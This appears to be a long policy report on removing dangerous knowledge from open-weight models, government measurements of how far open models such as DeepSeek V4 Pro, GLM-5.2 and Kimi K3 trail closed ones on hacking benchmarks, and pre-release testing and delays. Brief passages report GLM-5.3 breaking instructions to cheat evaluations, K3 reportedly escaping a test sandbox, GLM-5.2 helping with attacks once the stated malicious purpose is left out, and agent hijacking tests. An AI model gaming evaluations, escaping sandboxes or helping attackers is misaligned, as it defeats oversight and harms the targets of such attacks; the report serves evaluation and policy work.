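Unlearning did the most damage to medical knowledge, so someone who tested these models only as released would have picked it as the best protection. Yet undoing it took only about 50% more retraining than undoing filtering alone. Suppression during training withstood about 20 times as much retraining as filtering, and its advantage grew with model size. Even so, the 2.09 million tokens needed to undo it are only about 0.01% of the text the model originally learned from.

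These token counts are far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. A model may learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers well before it can answer questions about them.

Another approach confines the unwanted knowledge to a small set of weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights before publishing. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how one training run could produce both a full model for trusted users and a safer one for everyone else. The experiments used models with at most 254 million weights, and the researchers expected the safer version to remain vulnerable to users supplying the deleted information in the prompt.

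### Filtering in near-frontier models

Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss with the filters from GPT-4o, which target material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Judging by its biology scores, gpt-oss still had far more knowledge of the subject than the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI filtered too little or a more capable model can fill in more of the gaps that filtering leaves. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers do some basic filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content did not specify what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result.

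Thinking Machines, which developed the open-weight Inkling models, calls removing dangerous knowledge "an active research question rather than an established solution" in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It based its case for releasing Inkling on tests, including tests of copies it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

Filtering also achieves less if a rival developer releases an equally capable unfiltered model, because an attacker can download that model instead of retraining the filtered one.

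*Position* (2026) argues that filtering can also be used for censorship, since a government or company can keep any subject it dislikes out of a model. Filtering a public dataset could also affect other models trained on it without their developers knowing. Publishing what was removed would help outsiders check for this, but it would give attackers a list of useful material. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but kept the removed documents private.

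### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on specific experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work. A model learns these from particular documents and can't easily deduce them. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. They don't expect it to work for general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't require precise knowledge.

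Hacking depends much more on ordinary programming skill. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code, work out what it does and notice where it goes wrong, just as a programmer does to fix one. A developer could filter out malware and accounts of past attacks, but the model would probably still learn much of the ability from millions of ordinary programs. Filtering out those programs as well would make the model useless for coding, which is one of the main things people want it for.

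OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are consistent with this, since the model's hacking attempts failed mostly because of ordinary mistakes. Correcting those mistakes to make the model a better coding assistant would also make it better at hacking. A model can also often try an attack on a copy of the software and see immediately whether it worked, whereas a biology experiment needs a laboratory and may take weeks.

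None of the experiments described here tried to filter out hacking skill, so the argument against filtering it is based on reasoning about how the skill works. The case for filtering biology knowledge is not settled either. Thinking Machines warns that a capable model might work out for itself what its developer removed, and that dangerous and ordinary knowledge may be hard to separate. Glarou and Jaggi found that removing medical documents raised the error on biology questions about a third as much as on medical questions, but Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable drop in performance on multiple-choice biology questions.

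### What an evaluator has to measure

An evaluator has to know how hard a safeguard is to remove before calling it durable. Measuring this requires a similar model without the safeguard, so that the evaluator can tell when an attack has fully succeeded. Maiwald and colleagues give the example of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model whose developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers improved some of its risky abilities by fine-tuning it on such viruses, but without an unfiltered Evo 2, nobody can say how much of the safeguard they had undone. Training a frontier model twice would be very expensive, so a developer might have to compare pairs of smaller models and use the results to estimate how durable the safeguard is in the larger one.

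The evaluator should then keep attacking until the model recovers, or report that the attack stopped before it did. The attacks also need to be strong. Glarou and Jaggi, for instance, used whichever training settings undid each safeguard fastest. Tse and colleagues list other changes to try, including editing the weights, compressing the model and merging it with another. They also warn that poorly designed tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

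An evaluator should count the data and expertise needed to retrain the model, as well as the computing, and should test the model with documents and search tools both before and after retraining. The evaluator also has to check how the safeguard affects useful abilities, especially in neighbouring subjects.

Even a thorough test of this kind may not show how dangerous the recovered model is. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet links a protein model's scores to the harm somebody could do with it.

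## DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2: how far open models trail closed ones

Much of the benefit of keeping a dangerous model closed, or of filtering what an open model learns, lasts only until someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable unrestricted model. In 2026 two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and UK AISI, tried to measure how long that takes. Both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. For V4 Pro alone, estimates of how far its capabilities lag behind those of closed models range from about two months to about eight.

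### Turning test scores into months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to find the closed model that scores about the same as a new open one and count the months between their releases. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead started with each leading closed model and counted the months until the first open model matched or beat it.

In data up to the third quarter of 2025, open models trailed closed ones by four months on the Artificial Analysis index of well-known benchmarks, and by at most eight months on METR's tasks, which are graded by how long they would take a person. UK AISI suggested that the two gaps may differ because developers outside the leading group tune their models more heavily to mainstream benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long, multi-step tasks.

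Some closed models had no open equal yet, so nobody could say how long their lead would last. If open models take unusually long to match a recent jump in ability, a measure that counts only closed models already matched won't show the longer lag at first.

Other general estimates are less precise. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at less than a year. These figures suggest that the gap narrowed, but they come from different tests, so the size of the change is uncertain.

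### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI had already found that the gap varied by task when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The model answered 83.8% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 78.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4, and it beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. But it solved fewer of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified (56.2% against 66.7%) and fewer of the hacking exercises in Cybench (40.0% against 46.9%). OpenAI's gpt-oss, an older open model, scored 49.5% on Cybench, more than either.

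Few people seem to have used Kimi K2 Thinking at first. A month after release, it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Measuring the lag from the best open model therefore shows when a capability became available, which may be well before many people use it.

### CAISI's scale for comparing models

For V4 Pro, CAISI did estimate a lag in months. NIST reports the results on nine benchmarks in five domains:

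| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
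| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

Two of these tests use non-public questions. PortBench, which CAISI built, requires models to rewrite a working program in another programming language. For ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation that only a limited number of outside parties may have seen. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on both tests. It trailed by 39 points on the hacking challenges, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of them. On science and mathematics, V4 Pro trailed by at most six points.

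To put all the results on one scale, CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory. Examiners use this theory to work out how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. The version CAISI chose has one parameter for each task, its difficulty:

p = σ(θ − δ)

The probability that a model solves a task is p, the model's ability is θ, and the task's difficulty is δ. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time.

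The formula also implies that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference in their abilities.

CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each domain equal weight, and converted the abilities to a points scale. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28 points. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14).

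| V4 Pro's chance on a task | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 14 to 9 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 14 to 1 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 127 to 1 | 99% |

GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5's success rate should be only nine points higher, which is one reason the two models score almost the same on easy benchmarks.

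CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew trend lines through the leading US and Chinese models, and the US line ran roughly eight months ahead.

### What the eight-month figure leaves out

At the pace of 2025 and 2026, an eight-month lag meant a large difference in ability. If GPT-5 also belongs at about 800 points, the best public US models gained roughly 460 points between August 2025 and April 2026. At half that pace, the same difference in points would have meant a lag of about 16 months. The lag in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability stays the same or grows.

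The single score also averages V4 Pro's uneven abilities. The model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind on PortBench, so the ratio of 14 to 1 may not fit either subject well. ARC-AGI-2 probably had a large effect on the total, because each domain had equal weight and it was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, but skill at abstract puzzles matters little to someone worried about cyberattacks.

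CAISI's trend lines compare the United States with China. They can stand in for a comparison of closed and open models because the leading Chinese models CAISI tested had open weights. If a Chinese company kept its best model closed, or a US company released the weights of a model near the frontier, the lines would no longer measure how far open models trail closed ones.

### UK AISI's cyber study

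UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covered only hacking ability. The institute gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, and 19 suited a practitioner. The other 8 would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

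GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open models released from January to September 2025.

In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reads the results for V4 Pro less favourably. He places it somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would make the lag five to eight months. Matching a model to its nearest closed equivalent is approximate, and because there are only a few leading releases a year, the estimated lag can be off by several months.

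UK AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institute ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

On average, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. The best closed models must have passed V4 Pro's level even earlier, so V4 Pro trailed them by more than seven months on this range.

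UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than it has narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no one defending them, so getting through one doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

### Four answers for one model

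The estimates for V4 Pro now look like this:

| Tests | Closed models for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek chose and reported | About level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks | About level with Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI's cyber range | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's suite | About level with GPT-5 | About 8 months |

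NIST derived the two-month figure from DeepSeek's own published results. CAISI checked its set-up on GPQA Diamond and got the same result as DeepSeek, so the disagreement is mostly about which tests to count. V4 Pro did much worse on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out.

Which of the four lag figures matters most depends on the reader's concern. A company that wants a cheap model for scientific questions might reasonably go by DeepSeek's figure. Someone running a hospital's network should care more about the cyber tests, and most of all about whether a model can complete a whole attack.

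### GLM-5.2: closer on cyber than overall

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months, and with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a lag of about four months. UK AISI used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, so the cyber estimate is the best supported.

The drop from V4 Pro's eight-month lag to GLM-5.2's six-month lag is not an exact measure of progress. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, when it assessed GLM-5.2. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and V4 Pro 43.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

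Although GLM-5.2 lagged closed models by only four months, it was far behind the best of them on harder work. ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, a model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access.

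Early reports had made the gap sound smaller. In late June, Axios wrote in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent, citing tests by two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry. Semgrep tested how well models find one common flaw, which lets a user open other people's records by changing an identifier. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's coding tool at 37% and 28%, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. But spotting one kind of flaw is a much narrower skill than building a working attack on a browser.

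The security company Irregular saw a similar pattern when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did better on bounded technical tasks than on the other two sets of tests, which covered multi-stage attacks and open-ended searches for flaws in real software.

### Refusals and the gap that an attacker sees

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests from CAISI that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which require similar skills but state no bad intent. An attacker could therefore get help by leaving out the purpose, without modifying the weights.

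The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on its cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

These refusals make the lag harder to interpret. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards switched off. That is the right way to measure capability, but ordinary customers don't get those versions. An attacker whose requests Opus 4.7 declines may already find GLM-5.2 more useful, even though it is less capable.

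There is much less evidence on biology. CAISI checked how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models and much more often than the US ones. In Meta's April comparison, one unnamed open model slightly outscored Muse Spark on biological threats, so there was no lag on that test. UK AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other fields.

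GLM-5.2 did better at protecting its own users. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, and none hijacked an agent running on GLM-5.2, whereas DeepSeek's R1-0528 had been easy to hijack in 2025. The evaluated US closed models still held out longer against hijacking attacks that an automated system developed.

Z.ai had reported no results of its own on cyber abilities, safeguards or hijacking, and according to The Next Web it published no safety framework for the model. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out. By then the findings could help defenders and customers, but Z.ai could no longer use them to decide whether to release the weights.

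### Do private tests exaggerate the gap?

PortBench is CAISI's main evidence against Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 falls between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. GLM-5.2 scored 18 points below Opus 4.6, an older model than either, on PortBench, but only about 4 points below it on SWE-bench Verified, which is public. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI that its tasks are fair.

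This pattern is what we would expect if developers tuned their models to public tests. Clark suspects something similar of Kimi K3, Moonshot's next large model, and thinks open models sometimes don't generalise as well as the best closed ones. Clark's company sells closed models, but the scores give the suspicion some support. The pattern could also arise because strong models now score close together near the top of SWE-bench Verified, while PortBench still has room to separate them.

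The gap appears on a public test as well as on secret ones. V4 Pro scored 14 points below Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive, which is public. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 Pro to the benchmarks it reported, or the model may be worse at long technical tasks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require new tests of both kinds, matched for difficulty.

### Do limited tests understate open models?

UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. The prompt alone can affect scores. CAISI used one recommended by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it.

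The software around a model matters more for hacking. eWeek reports that in Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, the best result for an open model. Claude Opus solved 35 when it ran inside Graphistry's own specialised tool. Better tools can also raise closed models' scores, so they don't necessarily narrow the gap. But a lag measured in the month an open model is released can't include later improvements to the tools around it.

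On narrow tasks, the open models still matched the same closed models when UK AISI raised the computing limit to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

With the same token limit, a full run on the cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI used other companies to run the open models, so actual costs may differ. At the advertised prices, one Opus run costs as much as about 71 runs of V4 Pro. Extra runs help if a model fails through bad luck, but not if it lacks a skill that the attack requires.

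Scores can also be too high. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular later tested Z.ai's next model and found that it had broken instructions in some evaluations. An evaluator who counts only correct answers would credit a model with skill it had not shown.

### After July

UK AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would soon match the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic provided part of the answer by comparing the ability of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview to build complete attacks.

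Most open models trail closed ones by more than the leading open models do. In November, Reflection AI reported that its Beam model beat every Western open-weight model on offensive cyber tests but did not match the best open models. The lag that CAISI and UK AISI measured applies to only one or two leading open models at a time, though an attacker needs only one such model.

### Whether open models learn from closed ones

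Closed developers might be able to influence the lag if their rivals depend on copying them. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai may have illegally distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that it trained GLM-5.2 on those models' outputs. Axios treated the claim as unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to the publication.

GPT-5.5 came out in April and GLM-5.2 in June. Two months is little time to train a large model from scratch, but it could be enough to collect GPT-5.5's answers and use them in the last stages of training. GLM-5.2's much lower scores on ExploitBench and PortBench don't rule this out, because a model can learn to imitate good answers without gaining all the ability behind them. Heavy tuning to public benchmarks would produce similar scores, so test results alone can't show whether this happened. Records of unusually heavy use of the closed models, or of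 GLM-5.2's training data, would be much better evidence.

If distillation played a large part, OpenAI and Anthropic could lengthen the lag by detecting mass copying and blocking the accounts responsible. They could also limit access to their strongest models to keep rivals from collecting those models' answers. If GLM-5.2's performance comes mainly from Z.ai's own research, these measures would have little effect on when the next open model catches up.

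## Kimi K3: a government test days before the weights were published

CAISI tested R1 and GLM-5.2 after their weights were public, too late for the results to affect either release. But CAISI and UK AISI published their results for Kimi K3 in July 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

### Eleven days in July

Moonshot began offering K3 through its own service on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on the 27th. Until then, outside developers could not inspect the model, modify it or run it themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1.

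K3 came close to the best closed models on general benchmarks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on one test and second to Claude Fable 5 on another, which measures how well a model does office work as an agent. Someone who saw only those results might have expected K3 to be nearly as good at hacking.

Earlier in July, UK AISI had said it would test K3 once the weights were public. Instead, UK AISI and CAISI tested the hosted model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

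### What the institutes tested

They used ExploitBench, with its 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. According to TechInformed, it grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The network attack starts with reconnaissance and breaking into a website, continues with stealing passwords and moving between machines, and ends with copying data out. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

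| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 made progress on many of the browser flaws but never turned one into a complete attack. On the network, it finished all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network.

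Ten runs are too few to show how often K3 would succeed. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts might alert someone in a real network, but the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Four publicly released closed models had already completed the network, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. K3 was much less reliable, but it could sometimes finish one of AISI's multi-step attacks about three months after GPT-5.5 was released in April. AISI's *Blog* describes GPT-5.5 as only the second model to finish one.

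### Why the assessment was preliminary

UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests, citing the "specifics" of how K3 was hosted without elaborating. A plausible reason is that testing a model on its developer's servers reveals the questions to the developer, and UK AISI had not used developers' own services for the open-weight models it tested earlier. If that is the reason, testing before the weights are public gives evaluators more time to influence a release but limits which tests they can safely use.

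K3's overall cyber rating therefore came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings were based on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The institutes placed K3 on the points scale that CAISI had used for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a wider margin of error, and did not give a lag in months.

The size of the gap also depends on which US models the institutes used. Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the models were unnamed. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. An average of 76% probably means that the institutes compared K3 with something newer. K3's 32% is much closer to GPT-5.5's score, though the comparison is rough because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between the two assessments.

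The US models ran with their system-level safeguards off, as in the GLM-5.2 assessment, so an attacker choosing between K3 and a US model with its safeguards on would see a smaller gap than the one measured.

K3 might also have got further on the network if it had been allowed more tokens. UK AISI and CAISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, but an attacker can set a higher limit. UK AISI had found in other work that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears.

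### What the safeguards finding means

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the simulated network. Moonshot controlled all access to K3 at the time, so it could have used classifiers and monitoring. It may have monitored use without blocking anything, and the institutes could not have seen this monitoring from outside.

The joint assessment included no results for requests that state a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 had refused most requests of that kind, and K3 may have had some refusal training that these tests did not trigger. In any case, better refusals would have helped mainly while K3 was available only through Moonshot.

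### Reassurance and alarm

Much of the press coverage was reassuring. Shen's report for the South China Morning Post led with the gap between K3 and its US rivals. When the weights came out, The Decoder repeated that K3's cyber abilities were far behind those of frontier models.

Other commentators were more worried about the safeguards. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes K3 as leading a group of Chinese models whose coding skill, open weights, low cost and lack of guardrails had alarmed national security officials. K3's low cost is doubtful, because Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which was not a discount price.

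The assessment supports both readings, but neither addresses what publishing K3 would add. The leading US models were closed, so attackers could not download them. The relevant comparison was with GLM-5.2, which the institutes considered the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. The release would raise the best ExploitBench score available from downloadable weights by 8 points and the average progress on the network by six steps. It would also make a model that could occasionally finish the whole attack publicly available, apparently for the first time. That is a substantial increase for one release, even though K3 was well short of the best closed models.

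The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for K3's uneven abilities. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a developer copying Claude's answers would collect many good examples of programming but few of offensive hacking. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the progress of open models trained on their outputs. But as with GLM-5.2, heavy tuning to popular benchmarks could produce the same pattern, so the test results do little to support the accusation.

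### Who could have stopped the release

Moonshot could have postponed the release at any time before 27 July, but four days was too short to do much else. It could have added refusal training, but other people could then have removed it. Taking hacking skill out of the finished model would have required much more work, and retraining might still have restored it.

A delay could still have been useful. The institutes could have agreed on a way to run the rest of their tests, and Moonshot could have watched for misuse while it was still able to close accounts. A month later, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3.

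Moonshot does not appear to have replied publicly to the assessment. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company did not respond to a request for comment on its plans. Two days after the results came out, K3's Hugging Face page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), was still counting down to 27 July.

UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, and they did not ask Moonshot to wait. Nobody seems to have said beforehand what result would justify a delay. If K3 had completed the network in seven runs out of ten, the institutes could have published a more alarming assessment, but Moonshot would have been just as free to publish the weights.

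The US government threatened Moonshot that week over alleged copying, not over K3's hacking skill. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the accusation on 22 July, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned the next day that sanctions were possible if the government confirmed the theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration was defending open-weight models at the same time. The government could have learned more about K3's hacking skill from a further test, but the test would not have settled whether Moonshot had copied Fable.

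Notebookcheck reported in late July that the government had adopted no order, regulation or ban. One option was the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have required US firms to get a special licence before doing business with Moonshot. That would have put pressure on Moonshot, but it could still have uploaded the files from Beijing. Even if Hugging Face had refused them, other hubs could have hosted them.

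China's government was better placed to stop a Beijing company, but it was encouraging releases like this one. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China reports. After the US accusations, the Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese developers had distilled US models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

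### What Moonshot kept after publishing

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as planned. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) calls the licence a modified MIT licence, but *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the terms and notes that the licence no longer uses that name. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million over any 12 months. TechInformed adds that this condition does not apply to internal use.

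The licence could give Moonshot some influence over how people use K3, because few can run it themselves. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, so holding them in memory would take at least 20 graphics processors of a kind that can run gpt-oss-120b with just one. Most users will probably go through a hosting company, and Willison found seven already offering K3 on the day of release. Moonshot could make monitoring or account bans a condition of its agreements with the large hosting companies.

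The US government could also target those agreements. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, reports one analyst's view that US law might treat downloading open weights as an exempt transfer of information, whereas a contract between a US company and Moonshot would be much easier to block. But an attacker who rents enough processors can run the model without a contract with Moonshot, and a criminal who hosts it for others can ignore the licence.

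### Testing the published weights

Once the weights were public, the institutes could test K3 on their own machines, keep their questions private and retrain the model as an attacker might. They could also check whether the published model performed like the hosted one. UK AISI had planned to run the same tests on K3 as on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, which would have given a proper estimate of K3's lag.

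Neither institute appears to have published such a test. UK AISI's blog posts up to late October include the July assessment but no later test of K3. NIST updated its page on 12 August, but the main figures match those in July press reports. The institutes may have tested K3 privately, or moved on to newer models after Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August.

Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports that Frontier Security, a private company that looked at the public model, said in August that K3 had escaped from a test environment developed by UK AISI. The institute itself did not make this claim.

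### A change in the next model

Moonshot did act on cyber risk in October, when it introduced K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the text and practice environments used to develop the model, while keeping general coding skills. There is no evidence that the July assessment prompted this. China's proposal the week before to control exports of some AI hacking tools could also have been a reason.

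On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. If they are right, filtering doubled the model's failure rate but left most of its hacking ability in place, which would be expected if that ability comes largely from ordinary programming skill. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

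Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, it could have published K3 unchanged, since the best closed models were well ahead. Meta's 2025 rules likewise did not cover models slightly behind the frontier.

The filtering may also have come too late to remove much of the model's hacking ability. *JFinBench* (2026), a study of how models do on Japanese financial exams, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training. If that is right, Moonshot started from a model that had already learned to hack, and filtering the new data mostly limited how much better it got at hacking.

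## GLM-5.3: a developer delays its weights, then publishes them

Less than three weeks after Moonshot published K3, another Chinese developer, Z.ai, held back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, because it was so good at hacking. Z.ai launched the model on 14 August 2026 and released the weights on 28 August. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected" as training continued.

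The Standard quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, as saying he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner was not a neutral observer, but the releases of R1 and K3 fit what he said.

### Z.ai's own scores

Z.ai reported results on three tests of hacking skill:

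| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known flaws in real code and trigger them | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Build working attacks (869 tasks) | 29 | 36 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same tasks with more time | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

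Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. The Standard identifies the model in the last column as Mythos 5, although Z.ai labelled it Fable 5. Mythos 5 makes more sense, because Fable 5's safeguards would probably make it refuse much of this work.

All four models had similar scores on CyberGym, so GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 points over Mythos 5 means little. They differ much more in building attacks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 but well below Mythos 5.

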